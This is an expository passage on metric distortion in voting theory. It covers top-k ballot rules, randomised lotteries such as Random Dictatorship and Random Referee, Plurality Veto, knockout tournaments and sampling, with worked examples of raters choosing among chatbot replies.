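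Charikar and Ramakrishnan proved that these distances always satisfy the triangle inequality and fit the ballots. Sun and Zhu extended the proof from complete rankings to top-k ballots. Starting from any metric, the biased metric with the same x values lowers the cost of c* or leaves it unchanged, and does not shrink the gap between w and c*. The distortion of electing w is therefore

1 + max (average of z_v)/(average of y_v),

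where the maximum runs over the choice of c* and the x values. *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023) turns this into a test for voting rules. To show that a rule's distortion on a profile is at most 1 + 2λ, it is enough to check one linear constraint for each biased metric.

### From infinitely many metrics to 2m

The x values can still be any non-negative numbers, so there are infinitely many biased metrics. Sun and Zhu show that for ballots with one or two names, only 2m of them matter.

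They first fix the order of the x values from smallest to largest. On a top-2 ballot, this order determines which pair a and b gives y_v and which candidate gives z_v, so both averages are linear in the x values. Any list of x values in that order is a weighted sum of lists in which the candidates up to some point have the value 0 and the rest have the value 1. Because the averages are linear, the ratio for the sum cannot exceed the highest ratio among its parts. The adversary can therefore do just as well using only 0 and 1, which leaves at most 2^m metrics.

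Most of these are also unnecessary. Suppose two or more candidates have the value 0 and w has the value 1. A voter who lists w has room for only one other name, so her ballot puts w above at least one candidate with the value 0, and her z_v is 0. If a voter leaves w out, her z_v is 1. Since z_v doesn't depend on which other candidates have the value 0, the adversary can give that value to every candidate except w, which makes the average of y_v as small as possible.

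Two kinds of metric are left, with m of each. In one, the winner stands apart while all the other candidates share a single point, as in the near-copies metric. In the other, the best candidate stands apart from everyone else. Working out the ratio in each gives Sun and Zhu's formula for the distortion of electing w:

dist(w) = 1 + 2·max(approval term, domination term),

where

approval term = (1 − t_w)/t_w,

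domination term = max over c ≠ w of (1 − p_wc)/(1 − f_c).

t_w is the ballot share of w, f_c is the first-choice share of c, and p_wc is the share of voters whose ballots put w above c, including voters who list w but not c. The approval term is large when few voters list w. The domination term is large when a rival is the first choice of many voters and few voters rank w above that rival. For top-1 ballots, the domination term never exceeds the approval term, and the formula reduces to plurality's 2/f − 1.

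### Ten raters and four replies

Suppose ten raters each list their two favourites among four chatbot replies, a, b, c and d:

| Number of raters | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | d |
| 2 | b | d |
| 1 | d | b |
| 1 | b | c |
| 2 | c | b |

Reply a has the most first choices, and reply d is on the most ballots. The formula favours neither:

| Reply | First-choice share | Ballot share | Approval term | Domination term | Distortion |
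|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 40% | 40% | 1.50 | 0.86 | 4.00 |
| b | 30% | 60% | 0.67 | 0.75 | 2.50 |
| c | 20% | 30% | 2.33 | 1.17 | 5.67 |
| d | 10% | 70% | 0.43 | 1.17 | 3.33 |

Reply a does poorly because six of the ten raters leave it off their ballots. Reply d has a very good approval term, but its domination term against a is (1 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.4) = 1.17, since only three raters put d above a.

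We can check this against the distances. The adversary makes *a* the best reply and puts its four supporters at the same point as *a*, at distance 1 from *d*. The other six raters are at distance 1/2 from *a*. Of these six, the three who list *d* are at distance 1/2 from *d*, and the three who don't are at 3/2. The raters' average distance is 0.3 from *a* and 1.0 from *d*, a ratio of 3.33.

Reply b has the lowest distortion, 2.5, although it wins neither of the simple counts. An organiser can find it without a linear program by calculating the formula for each candidate, which takes a number of steps proportional to m² once the ballots have been counted.

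### The exact optimum for two names

Sun and Zhu also give a simpler rule, called majority-or-approval. If a candidate has at least half of the first choices, it wins. Otherwise the candidate on the most ballots wins. The majority clause handles elections like the one with 99 voters who list a and then b.

The formula gives a short proof of a bound on the rule's distortion. If w has at least half of the first choices, both terms are at most 1, so the distortion is at most 3. If no candidate has half, the most-listed candidate is on at least 2/m of the ballots, so its approval term is at most m/2 − 1. Its domination term is below 2, because the numerator is at most 1 and the denominator is more than 1/2. The distortion is therefore at most the larger of m − 1 and 5. With six or more candidates, this equals the lower bound, so no deterministic rule for top-2 ballots has a better worst case.

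On a particular profile, another choice may still be better. In the example with ten raters, majority-or-approval elects d, which has a distortion of 3.33, while b has a distortion of 2.5.

For four or five candidates, Sun and Zhu used a computer-assisted proof to find the best worst-case distortion, which lies between the lower bound and 5. Each candidate's distortion comes from one of m metrics, one for the approval term and m − 1 for the possible rivals in the domination term. They considered every way of assigning one of these metrics to each candidate, ruled out many assignments by hand, and used linear programs to check the rest, confirming that no profile gives every candidate a distortion above the stated value.

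| Candidates m | First choice only | Top-2 ballots | Complete rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 + 2√2 ≈ 3.83 | 3 |
| 5 | 9 | √17 ≈ 4.12 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 2m − 1 | m − 1 | 3 |

With three candidates, a voter's first and second choices give the full ranking. With four, adding a second choice to the ballot lowers the best possible distortion guarantee from 7 to 3.83, and adding a third lowers it only a little further, to 3. With six or more, a second choice still cuts the guarantee by slightly more than half, but the guarantee rises well above 3 as the number of candidates, m, grows.

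In the worst profile for four candidates, about 41% of the voters list a and then c, another 41% list b and then d, and the remaining 17% list c and d, half of them in each order. The favourites a and b are each missing from 59% of the ballots. The second choices c and d each appear on 59%, but only the last group of voters ranks c above a and d above b. All four candidates have a distortion of 3.83.

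### Three names or more

The reduction to 2m metrics fails when ballots list three names. On a top-2 ballot, the order of the x values determines which pair gives y_v. But suppose a voter lists b, then the best candidate c*, then w, and leaves out d. The pair b and c* gives a difference of x_b, while the pair w and d gives x_w − x_d. Which difference is larger depends on the x values themselves, not just their order, so y_v is no longer linear, and the worst case can have x values strictly between 0 and 1.

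In Sun and Zhu's four-candidate example, the values 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 1 give one candidate a distortion of 9.4. With only the values 0 and 1, that candidate's distortion is at most 6.2. A top-3 ballot for four candidates determines the complete ranking, so the reduction fails for complete rankings too.

Even when the values 0 and 1 are enough, the 2m metrics may not be. A voter who ranks three candidates can list w below two others, both of which may have the value 0, and it then matters which candidates have that value. In another of Sun and Zhu's examples, a metric with two candidates at 0 gives a distortion of 7/3, while none of the 2m metrics gives more than 2.

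Both examples concern the distortion of one candidate on one profile. Sun and Zhu conjecture that the 2m metrics may still give the right answer for the worst profile, for every m and k. If so, their computer-assisted method could find the exact optimum for any given number of candidates and ballot length. They also ask whether, for each k, the optimum is exactly 2m/k − 1 once there are enough candidates, as it is for top-2 ballots with six or more candidates.

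Until someone settles this, the known guarantees for ballots of moderate length are surprisingly weak. An organiser with longer ballots can always ignore everything after the second name and use majority-or-approval, which guarantees m − 1 for six or more candidates. The general bound of 6m/k + 1 is worse than that for every k up to 6. With 20 candidates, the best of the guarantees described here are:

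| Names per ballot k | Lower bound | Best guarantee | Source of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 39 | Plurality |
| 2 | 19 | 19 | Majority-or-approval |
| 5 | 7 | 19 | Majority-or-approval on the first two names |
| 7 | 4.7 | 18.1 | Two-arrow bound, 6m/k + 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 13 | Two-arrow bound, 6m/k + 1 |
| 20 | 3 | 3 | Rule of Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah |

The third, fourth and fifth names on a top-5 ballot like New York City's probably improve the worst case, since the lower bound falls from 19 to 7 and the rule based on linear programs uses all five names. However, these results do not prove that they do.

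## Drawing the winner at random from short ballots

With first-choice ballots and m candidates, the best deterministic rule has distortion 2m − 1. A lottery based on the same ballots can keep expected distortion below 3 for any number of candidates. The simplest such lottery is Random Dictatorship, in which the organiser draws one voter at random and elects that voter's first choice. Each candidate's probability of winning is its share of first choices.

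### Why Random Dictatorship stays below 3

Let s_c be the first-choice share of candidate c, and D_c the distance from c to the best candidate c*. Voters who rank c first lose nothing if c wins instead of c*, since c is at least as close to them. Everyone else loses at most D_c, by the triangle inequality. So

SC(c) ≤ SC(c*) + (1 − s_c)·D_c.

The supporters of c also make c* more costly. For each of them, D_c ≤ d(v, c) + d(v, c*) ≤ 2·d(v, c*), so they are at least D_c/2 away from c*. Averaging over all voters gives

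SC(c*) ≥ (1/2) · Σ s_c·D_c, summed over all candidates c.

Random Dictatorship elects c with probability s_c, so its expected cost exceeds SC(c*) by at most Σ s_c·(1 − s_c)·D_c. Without the factors 1 − s_c, this sum would be at most 2·SC(c*), which gives a bound of 3 on the ratio. The factors lower the bound to 3 − 2s, where s is the smallest first-choice share of any candidate with at least one first choice. A candidate far from c* would be a bad winner, but its probability of winning equals its share of first choices, and the voters who rank it first are also far from c*.

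With n voters, the smallest such share is at least 1/n, so the distortion is at most 3 − 2/n, as Anshelevich and Postl showed. Their worst-case example has two candidates, x and y. Suppose 999 voters are at x, and one voter, who prefers y, is halfway between x and y. The voters' total distance to y is 1,999 times their total distance to x, and y wins with probability 1/1000, so the expected ratio is 2.998.

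The lone voter in this example hardly cares who wins. The bound falls if voters prefer their favourites more strongly. Anshelevich and Postl call voters α-decisive if each is at most α times as far from her favourite as from any other candidate, and they show that Random Dictatorship has distortion at most 2 + α − 2/n for such voters. If every voter is located at her favourite, α is 0 and the distortion is below 2. This happens, for example, when committee members elect a chair from among themselves and each wants the job.

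### The exact distortion of a first-choice lottery

The same two inequalities work for any lottery based on first choices. If candidate c wins with probability q_c, the expected cost exceeds SC(c*) by at most Σ q_c·(1 − s_c)·D_c. Dividing by the lower bound on SC(c*) gives a ratio of two sums, which cannot exceed the largest ratio between matching terms. The distortion is therefore at most

1 + 2 · max over c of q_c·(1 − s_c)/s_c.

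The near-copies metric shows that this bound is exact. If the adversary sets apart the candidate w with the largest term, then w costs 1 − s_w/2 and every other candidate costs s_w/2, so the expected cost of the lottery is

s_w/2 + q_w·(1 − s_w),

and dividing by s_w/2 gives the formula. Gross, Anshelevich and Xia (2017), in *Vote Until Two of You Agree*, proved the upper bound in essentially this form. Candidates without any first choices must have probability 0, because otherwise the distortion is unbounded.

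If one candidate is certain to win, the formula reduces to plurality's 2/s − 1. If q equals s for every candidate, as in Random Dictatorship, the formula gives 3 − 2s, where s is the smallest share, so the bound for Random Dictatorship is exact on every profile.

### The best lottery

The organiser wants to make the largest of the terms q_c·(1 − s_c)/s_c as small as possible, while the probabilities add up to 1. Lowering one candidate's probability means raising another's, so the best choice makes all the terms equal. Each candidate's probability must then be proportional to s_c/(1 − s_c), and the distortion is

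1 + 2/T, where T = Σ s_c/(1 − s_c).

(If one candidate has every first choice, it simply wins.) With two candidates, this is the lottery proportional to squared vote counts.

Suppose three candidates have first-choice shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their weights s/(1 − s) are 1.5, 0.429 and 0.111, so T is 2.04 and the best lottery has a distortion of about 1.98. The table compares it with other rules:

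| Rule | Winning probabilities | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 100%, 0%, 0% | 2.33 |
| Random Dictatorship | 60%, 30%, 10% | 2.80 |
| Proportional to squares | 78%, 20%, 2% | 2.04 |
| Best lottery | 74%, 21%, 5% | 1.98 |

Random Dictatorship does worse than plurality here, because it elects the least popular candidate 10% of the time. It does better when support is scattered. If ten candidates have equal shares, its distortion is 2.8 and plurality's is 19.

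Equal shares are also the worst case for the best lottery. The function s/(1 − s) is convex (it curves upwards), so T is smallest when all m shares equal 1/m. T is then m/(m − 1), which gives a distortion of 3 − 2/m. Gross and colleagues proved that no first-choice lottery can guarantee less. The exact formula gives a short proof, because when all shares are 1/m, the lottery must give some candidate a probability of at least 1/m, and that candidate's term alone makes the distortion at least 3 − 2/m.

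Kempe reached the same guarantee with a mixture of two rules. With probability 1/(m − 1), the organiser uses the lottery proportional to squares, and otherwise uses Random Dictatorship. We can check his bound with the exact formula. For a candidate with share s, the term q·(1 − s)/s is largest when all the other candidates have equal shares. Even then, it falls short of 1 − 1/m by

(ms − 1)²·(1 + (m − 2)s) / (m(m − 1)(ms² − 2s + 1)),

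which is never negative and is 0 when s = 1/m. On the shares in the table, the mixture has a distortion of 2.16. That is slightly worse than proportional to squares, but the squares alone give no constant guarantee. If one of 100 candidates has 10% of the first choices and the others share the rest equally, the leading candidate wins 55% of the time, and the distortion is 10.9.

Lotteries also help with split votes. In the example of the grieving user, three of the four replies are rewordings of one secular message, and each of the four is the favourite of a quarter of the raters. Any deterministic choice has a distortion of 7. The best lottery draws each reply a quarter of the time, so the user gets some version of the secular message 75% of the time, and the distortion is 2.5. If the developer had offered the secular message only once, the best lottery would have drawn it 90% of the time,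 since a share of 0.75 has nine times the weight of a share of 0.25. Splitting the message into three versions therefore lowers its probability from 90% to 75%. Under Random Dictatorship, splitting doesn't change the probability, because the copies' shares add up to 75% however many copies there are.

### Asking only a few voters

The best lottery depends on every candidate's first-choice share, so the organiser has to collect and count all the ballots. Random Dictatorship needs only one voter, and two other rules come close to the optimal guarantee with a handful of voters.

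The first is 2-Agree, introduced by Gross and colleagues. The organiser asks randomly drawn voters for their favourite candidate until one candidate has been named twice, and that candidate wins. With m candidates, this takes at most m + 1 draws. A candidate with little support is unlikely to be the first named twice, which lowers the risk of electing an outlier. But with many candidates, 2-Agree favours the leading candidate too much when that candidate's share is still small, and its distortion exceeds 3 when there are seven or more candidates.

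Fain, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Random Dictators with a Random Referee*, proposed Random Oligarchy, which needs only three voters. If at least two of them name the same candidate, it wins. Otherwise the organiser picks one of the three named candidates at random. To find the distortion, consider a candidate with first-choice share p. It wins with probability 3p² − 2p³ by being named at least twice. It can also win after being named once, if the other two voters disagree with each other, and this is most likely when the remaining candidates have equal shares. Putting the total into the formula for first-choice lotteries gives

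1 + 2 · max over p of [1 − 2p² + p³ − (1 − p)³/(m − 1)],

which matches the bound Fain and colleagues give. It stays below 3 for every m.

| Candidates m | Best possible, 3 − 2/m | Random Oligarchy | 2-Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.333 | 2.360 | 2.335 |
| 4 | 2.500 | 2.515 | 2.551 |
| 6 | 2.667 | 2.673 | 2.896 |
| 8 | 2.750 | 2.754 | 3.178 |

In the worst case, then, counting everyone's first choices hardly improves on asking three people. On a particular profile it may help more.

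### Reasons to misreport

All these guarantees assume that voters name their real favourites. Under Random Dictatorship, they have no reason to do anything else. A voter's ballot matters only if the organiser draws it, and then it decides the winner, so naming anyone but her favourite can only hurt her, however other people vote.

A rule that improves on Random Dictatorship has to give this up. Gross and colleagues cite a theorem by Feldman, Fiat and Golomb that, with three or more candidates, no rule under which honesty is always best can guarantee a distortion below 3. (Random Dictatorship's 3 − 2/n approaches 3 as the electorate grows.)

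Under the best lottery, a voter can gain by voting for someone other than her favorite. Suppose 100 voters give a, b and c first-choice shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. One supporter of c likes b almost as much and strongly dislikes a. If she votes for b instead, c's chance of winning falls by 0.6 percentage points, but b's rises by 0.9 and a's falls by 0.3. She gains because, with weights s/(1 − s), a vote adds more weight to a candidate who already has more support. Under Random Dictatorship, the same switch would move one percentage point of winning probability from c to b and leave a's chance unchanged.

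Voters can have little to gain from misreporting their preferences under 2-Agree. With three to eight candidates and at least 50 voters, Gross and colleagues calculate that an honest voter's expected distance from the winner is at most 5% greater than with her best misreport. In very small electorates, the difference can reach 30%. They suggest that people with any other small incentive to be honest might never bother to vote strategically. This is plausible, but they did not test it on real voters.

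### Ballots with two or more names

Longer ballots help lotteries much less than they help deterministic rules. Gross and colleagues prove that for k below m/2, every top-k lottery has distortion at least

3 − 2/⌊m/k⌋,

where ⌊m/k⌋ is m/k rounded down. They divide the candidates into ⌊m/k⌋ groups of k, and the voters into equally many groups of equal size. All the voters in a group list the same k candidates, and no two groups of voters list the same ones. A lottery that might elect a candidate left over from the division has unbounded distortion, since nobody listed that candidate.

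Each group of candidates then acts like one candidate in a first-choice election. Some group wins with probability at least 1/⌊m/k⌋, and the adversary can separate that group from the others in the near-copies metric. The calculation for equal first-choice shares gives the bound.

The cyclic profile, on which voter i lists candidates i to i + k − 1, gives a stronger bound for k of 2 or more. The adversary picks a candidate c as the best. Voters who rank c first are at c, and all other voters are at distance 1/2 from c. Each voter is equally far from c and from the candidates she ranks above c, and every other candidate is 1 farther from her than c is. This is a biased metric, so it fits the ballots.

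We can now count. A voter who lists c in position j puts j − 1 candidates above it, and a voter who leaves c out puts k candidates above it. The average over all voters is k(2m − k − 1)/(2m). If the lottery gives every candidate probability 1/m, the expected extra distance is therefore

(1/m)·[m − 1 − k(2m − k − 1)/(2m)].

The cost of c is (m − 1)/(2m). Dividing the extra distance by this cost and adding 1 gives a distortion of

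3 − k(2m − k − 1)/(m(m − 1)).

Making the lottery uneven does not avoid this. The profile is symmetric across the candidates, so every lottery has the same expected cost when averaged over the m possible choices of c. At least one choice of c must then give a distortion at or above the average. Another metric might give a higher distortion on this profile, so the formula is only a lower bound.

With ten candidates, the lower bounds are:

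| Ballot length k | Any deterministic rule | Lotteries, grouped ballots | Lotteries, cyclic profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 9 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| 3 | 5.67 | 2.33 | 2.47 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.00 | 2.22 |

For k = 5, the grouped ballots no longer apply, and the 2 in the table is the general lower bound for lotteries.

An organiser can always use only first choices and guarantee 3 − 2/m. For ten candidates, the best possible guarantee for a lottery is therefore between 2.62 and 2.8 with top-2 ballots, and between 2.22 and 2.8 with top-5 ballots. The upper and lower bounds are close when ballots are short compared with the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, first choices alone guarantee 2.98, and top-5 ballots cannot bring this below 2.90. If voters list half of a very large field, the cyclic lower bound is about 2.25.

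A simpler space doesn't help much either. Fain and colleagues show that for constant k, the distortion of every top-k lottery approaches at least 2 as the numbers of voters and candidates grow, even if everyone is on a plane and every voter is at the same point as her favourite candidate.

### Bad draws

An expected distortion of 2.8 can describe very different risks. Suppose ten candidates have equal first-choice shares, so the lottery gives each a 10% chance. In the near-copies metric, nine of the candidates are equally good, and the tenth's total distance from the voters is 19 times as large as theirs. The proof by Gross and colleagues uses a star-shaped metric instead. The best candidate and its supporters are at the centre, and each of the other nine candidates is at the end of its own spoke, with its supporters halfway along. Each of those nine has three times the best candidate's total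 distance from the voters. The expected distortion is 2.8 in both metrics, but the organiser faces a 10% chance of a very large loss in the first and a 90% chance of a moderate loss in the second.

To tell such cases apart, Fain and colleagues use squared distortion. They square the ratio of the winner's cost to the lowest cost, take the expected value over the lottery, and then take the worst case over all profiles and consistent metrics. In the example, the expected squared ratio is 0.9·9 + 0.1·1 = 8.2 for the star and 0.1·361 + 0.9·1 = 37 for the near-copies metric. A limit on squared distortion also limits the chance of a very bad draw more tightly. Since the ratio is never below 1, an expected ratio of at most 3 allows a ratio of 30 or more with a probability of up to 2/29, or about 6.9%. If the expected squared ratio is at most 21, that probability is at most 20/899, or about 2.2%.

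Top-k lotteries can't provide such a limit when there are many candidates. Fain and colleagues prove that for any constant k, their squared distortion grows at least linearly with m, even if every voter submits a ballot. Grouped ballots show why. Some group has a probability of at least 1/⌊m/k⌋, and if the adversary isolates that group, electing one of its members costs 2⌊m/k⌋ − 1 times the minimum. The squared distortion is then at least

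4⌊m/k⌋ − 3.

For top-2 ballots and 100 candidates, this is 197.

A deterministic rule is no safer with the same ballots. When ten candidates have equal shares of first choices, plurality can elect one whose total distance from the voters is 19 times the minimum. Because it elects that candidate with certainty, its squared distortion is 361. A deterministic rule needs more information to avoid this problem. With complete rankings, it can limit distortion to 3, and therefore squared distortion to 9.

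Random Dictatorship can also have very high squared distortion, even with two candidates. In the example with one dissenter among 1,000 voters, its squared distortion is 3,997, and this figure grows in proportion to the number of voters. The best first-choice lottery elects the dissenter's candidate only about once in a million draws, and its squared distortion on that profile is about 5. An organiser who has everyone's first choices and worries about rare but very bad outcomes therefore has good reason to use the best lottery, although it gives some voters a reason to misreport.

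A related objection to lotteries is that voters may feel uneasy about a rule that gives every candidate a chance, including some whom most people find unacceptable. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) and Seddighin and Seddighin's *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (2026) both raise this concern. However, Gross and colleagues point out that ancient Greece and the Venetian Republic used randomised procedures to make collective choices.

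With first-choice ballots, the exact formula shows how much excluding unpopular candidates from the draw raises the distortion. If the organiser keeps only some candidates and divides the probability among them in the same proportions as before, T no longer includes the weights of the excluded candidates. For shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, dropping the third candidate raises the distortion only from 1.98 to 2.04. But if ten candidates have equal shares, keeping five raises it from 2.8 to 4.6, and keeping two raises it to 10. Shortening the list therefore raises the distortion much less when a few candidates have most of the support than when support is scattered.

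Drawing more voters makes it less likely that the organiser hears only from outliers. If a share ε of the voters hold a minority view, the chance that j independently drawn voters all hold it is ε^j. *Concentration of Distortion* (Fain, Fan and Munagala, 2020) turns this into a guarantee for any number of candidates, but the guarantee relies on voters comparing the favourites that the sampled voters named. A top-k ballot lacks that information, because it doesn't distinguish a voter's (k+1)th choice from her last. A single comparison is enough to bound squared distortion. In Random Referee, a third random voter chooses between the favourites of two others, and the squared distortion is at most 21.

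## Asking follow-up questions instead of longer lists

In Random Referee, the third voter's question depends on which candidates the first two voters name, so the organiser can't print it on a ballot in advance. The lower bounds for top-k ballots assume that every voter answers the same question, once, and that restriction causes most of the loss. With twenty candidates and two names per voter, no deterministic rule for top-2 ballots can guarantee a distortion below 19. If the organiser chooses the second question after seeing earlier answers, two names per voter are enough to guarantee a distortion of at most 3, the same as with complete rankings.

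### Why one referee helps so much

Two voters, u and v, each name their favourite candidate, and t is the referee. Z_u is the distance from u to the best candidate c*, and Z_v and Z_t are defined the same way. As with Random Dictatorship, u's favourite is at most 2·Z_u from c*, and v's is at most 2·Z_v. The winner is one of these two favourites, so it is at most 2·max(Z_u, Z_v) from c*.

This bound is poor if v is an outlier, but the referee can then turn down v's favourite. Suppose she picks it anyway. It must be at least as close to her as u's favourite, which is at most Z_t + 2·Z_u away from her. By the triangle inequality, v's favourite is then at most 2·(Z_t + Z_u) from c*. Fain and colleagues combine the two cases. The winner is at most 2α from c*, where

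α = min( max(Z_u, Z_v), Z_t + min(Z_u, Z_v) ).

So the winner is close to c* whenever any two of the three voters are.

Write S for the social cost of c*, which is the average of Z over all voters. The winner's cost is at most S + 2α, and its square is at most S² + 4αS + 4α². Since α is at most Z_u + Z_v, its average is at most 2S, and the middle term adds at most 8S². For the last term, the square of the smaller of two numbers is at most their product, so

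α² ≤ Z_u·Z_t + Z_v·Z_t + Z_u·Z_v.

The organiser draws the three voters independently, so each product averages S², and the last term adds at most 12S². The total is 21S², which is the bound on squared distortion.

This sum contains only products of different voters' distances. The same calculation for Random Dictatorship would contain the square of a single voter's distance, which averages n·S² if one outlier accounts for all of the total distance. In the example with one dissenter among 1,000 voters, the dissenter's candidate now wins only if at least two of the three draws pick the dissenter, which happens about three times in a million, so the expected squared ratio falls from 3,997 to 13.

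A squared distortion of 21 implies an expected distortion of at most √21, or about 4.58. That is a weaker guarantee than Random Dictatorship's 3, although Random Referee does better in some simple spaces. If all voters are on a plane, each at the same point as her favourite, Fain and colleagues give a computer-assisted proof that Random Referee's distortion is below 1.97, and they conjecture that it is below 1.75. Top-k lotteries cannot guarantee a distortion below 2 in this setting. It is unclear whether more nominations would help. If the referee chose among the favourites of very many voters, she would usually find her own favourite among them, so the rule would usually give the same result as Random Dictatorship.

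### A veto from every voter

Deterministic rules can use follow-up questions too, as Kizilkaya and Kempe showed with *Plurality Veto* (2022). Each candidate starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first. Then each voter in turn removes one point from her least favourite among the candidates who still have points. The last candidate to reach zero points wins.

Suppose seven raters compare a religious reply, r, with three wordings of a secular one, s1, s2 and s3. The organiser never sees the full rankings in this table, only the first choices and the vetoes:

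| Rater | Ranking | Removes a point from | Points left for r, s1, s2, s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 3, 2, 1, 1 |
| 1 | r, s1, s2, s3 | s3 | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| 2 | r, s1, s2, s3 | s2 | 3, 2, 0, 0 |
| 3 | r, s1, s2, s3 | s1 | 3, 1, 0, 0 |
| 4 | s1, s2, s3, r | r | 2, 1, 0, 0 |
| 5 | s1, s2, s3, r | r | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 6 | s2, s1, s3, r | r | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| 7 | s3, s1, s2, r | s1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

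Reply s1 wins, with a distortion of 2.5 on these rankings. Because the four secular raters split their first choices, plurality would elect r, which has a distortion of 3.67. The vetoes let those four raters act together against r.

The order of the vetoes can change the winner in a close election. When two voters disagree about two candidates, whoever goes first gets her favourite. But the distortion is at most 3 for every order, and the proof is short.

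Imagine that each point carries the name of the voter who gave it. When voter v removes a point, pair her with the voter named on it, φ(v). Each voter removes one point and gave one point, so every voter appears exactly once on each side of the pairing. (A voter may be paired with herself.) The winner w still has points before every veto, so v could have vetoed w. She therefore likes w at least as much as the candidate she did veto, which is the favourite of φ(v). Call that favourite f. Then

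d(v, w) ≤ d(v, f) ≤ d(v, c*) + d(φ(v), c*) + d(φ(v), f) ≤ d(v, c*) + 2·d(φ(v), c*).

The last step holds because φ(v) is at least as close to her favourite as to c*. Averaging over all voters gives SC(w) ≤ 3·SC(c*).

The pairing is older than the veto procedure. *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah, 2020) first achieved a distortion of 3 with Plurality Matching, a rule based on this pairing. Munagala and Wang had already shown that a related condition would be enough, but they couldn't prove that some candidate always meets it. The veto procedure finds a candidate with such a pairing without a search. According to *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023), the procedure belongs to the same family as the vote-by-veto that Moulin described in 1981.

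The organiser can also stop after any number of vetoes and draw the winner at random, with each candidate's probability proportional to its remaining points. With no vetoes, this is Random Dictatorship. The distortion is at most 3 no matter when the organiser stops.

### Few bits but many rounds

In 2019, Kempe asked whether a deterministic rule with several rounds could reach constant distortion while each voter sends only on the order of log m bits. Plurality Veto does this with the best possible constant. Each voter sends two names, which take as many bits as a top-2 ballot. Kempe's lower bound for a single round does not apply, because a voter's second message depends on which candidates still have points.

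Two drawbacks remain. A voter has to consider every survivor to find her least favourite, and those who veto early may have to consider nearly the whole field. This matters less for a rater who has already read four replies to pick the best one. The process is also slow because voters veto one after another. An election with 1,000 voters takes about 1,000 rounds.

Chen and colleagues shorten the queue by running many small elections at once. In the first round, everyone names a favourite, and voters with the same favourite form a group. The organiser then merges the groups in stages, a few groups at a time. At each merger, the voters involved rank only the candidates that their groups have put forward, and the organiser finds the Plurality Veto winner from those rankings. That winner represents the merged group in the next stage.

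Each stage adds at most 2 to the distortion. By the pairing argument, the merged group's total distance from its new winner is at most twice its total distance from c*, plus the sum of each voter's distance from her favourite among the candidates put forward. That favourite is no further from her than her own group's previous winner, and the earlier stages already bound each group's total distance from its previous winner. The bound starts at 1 because every initial group gets its favourite. With r rounds, there are r − 1 stages, so the distortion is at most 2r − 1.

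Two rounds therefore give 3, but in the second round everyone must rank every candidate who received a first choice. This saves a lot of work if 100 candidates stand and only ten are anybody's favourite. If all 100 have some support, the options are:

| Method | Rounds | What each voter reports | Bits per voter | Distortion at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-or-approval | 1 | Her top two | 13.3 | 99 |
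| Plurality Matching | 1 | A complete ranking | 525 | 3 |
| Merging ten groups at a time | 3 | Her favourite, then two rankings of ten | 50 | 5 |
| Merging four groups at a time | 5 | Her favourite, then four rankings of four | 25 | 9 |
| Merging two groups at a time | 8 | Her favourite, then seven head-to-head choices | 13.6 | 15 |
| Plurality Veto | About n | Her favourite and one veto | 13.3 | 3 |

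Three rounds look like a good compromise, since they use less than a tenth as many bits as a complete ranking and still guarantee a distortion of at most 5. Using Plurality Veto for the mergers also matters, because for an arbitrary rule with low distortion, Chen and colleagues can prove only a bound that grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

### Knockout contests

An organiser may prefer to have the whole electorate choose between two candidates at a time by majority vote. Copeland's rule needs the result for every pair, which means 4,950 contests with 100 candidates. Anagnostides and colleagues asked how many of these contests an organiser can skip.

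The protocol is an ordinary knockout tournament. The organiser pairs up the candidates in any way, holds a majority vote on each pair, eliminates the losers and repeats until one candidate is left. Each contest eliminates one candidate, so a tournament with m candidates takes m − 1 contests, or 99 for 100 candidates.

To bound the distortion, take any eliminated candidate. It lost to somebody, who either won the tournament or lost in a later round to somebody else, and so on up to the winner. This gives a chain of majority wins from the tournament winner down to that candidate, with at most one link per round. Kempe's flow argument shows that a chain of ℓ majority wins limits the ratio of costs to 2ℓ + 1. A knockout has log₂ m rounds, rounded up, so its distortion is at most

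2·⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1.

For 100 candidates this is 15, compared with 5 for Copeland's rule. Anagnostides and colleagues also constructed elections in which the distortion of a knockout grows in proportion to log m.

The guarantee is weaker if the current champion instead meets one challenger after another, because a chain can then have m − 1 links and the same formula gives only 2m − 1. A knockout among 100 candidates also requires 99 comparisons from each voter. Merging two groups at a time gives the same guarantee of 15 with seven comparisons per voter, because each voter votes only in the contests that involve her own group.

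With fewer than m − 1 contests, no rule has bounded distortion, even if it picks its questions or its winner at random. If we draw a line between every two candidates who meet, fewer than m − 1 lines leave at least two groups of candidates with no contests between them. Suppose all the voters have the same ranking. The contest results are the same whether that ranking begins with one group or the other. All the voters could therefore be at distance 0 from the top candidate of either group and far from everyone else. A rule with bounded distortion would have to elect both of these candidates with certainty, which is impossible.

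### Asking a random sample

The organiser can also save effort by asking fewer people. Anagnostides and colleagues apply deterministic rules to complete rankings from a random sample of voters. With Plurality Matching, a sample on the order of m/ε² voters gives a distortion of at most 3 + ε with probability 0.99. With an approximate version of Copeland's rule, a sample on the order of log(m)/ε² voters gives at most 5 + ε with the same probability.

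Neither sample size depends on the number of voters. Doubling the number of candidates doubles the sample size for Plurality Matching but barely changes it for Copeland's rule. Halving ε quadruples both sample sizes.

The sample doesn't have to produce the same winner as the full electorate. Predicting that winner could take an enormous sample if the race is close, but a mistake in a close race does little harm. Suppose 49.5% of voters prefer a to b and the sample wrongly shows a majority for a. By the two-candidate bound, a's total distance from the voters is still at most 2/0.495 − 1 ≈ 3.04 times b's.

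The sample must be random, since a deterministic protocol needs information from many voters. A guarantee that holds with probability 0.99 doesn't limit how bad the result can be in the remaining 1% of samples, whereas the guarantees for lotteries limit the average cost over all draws.

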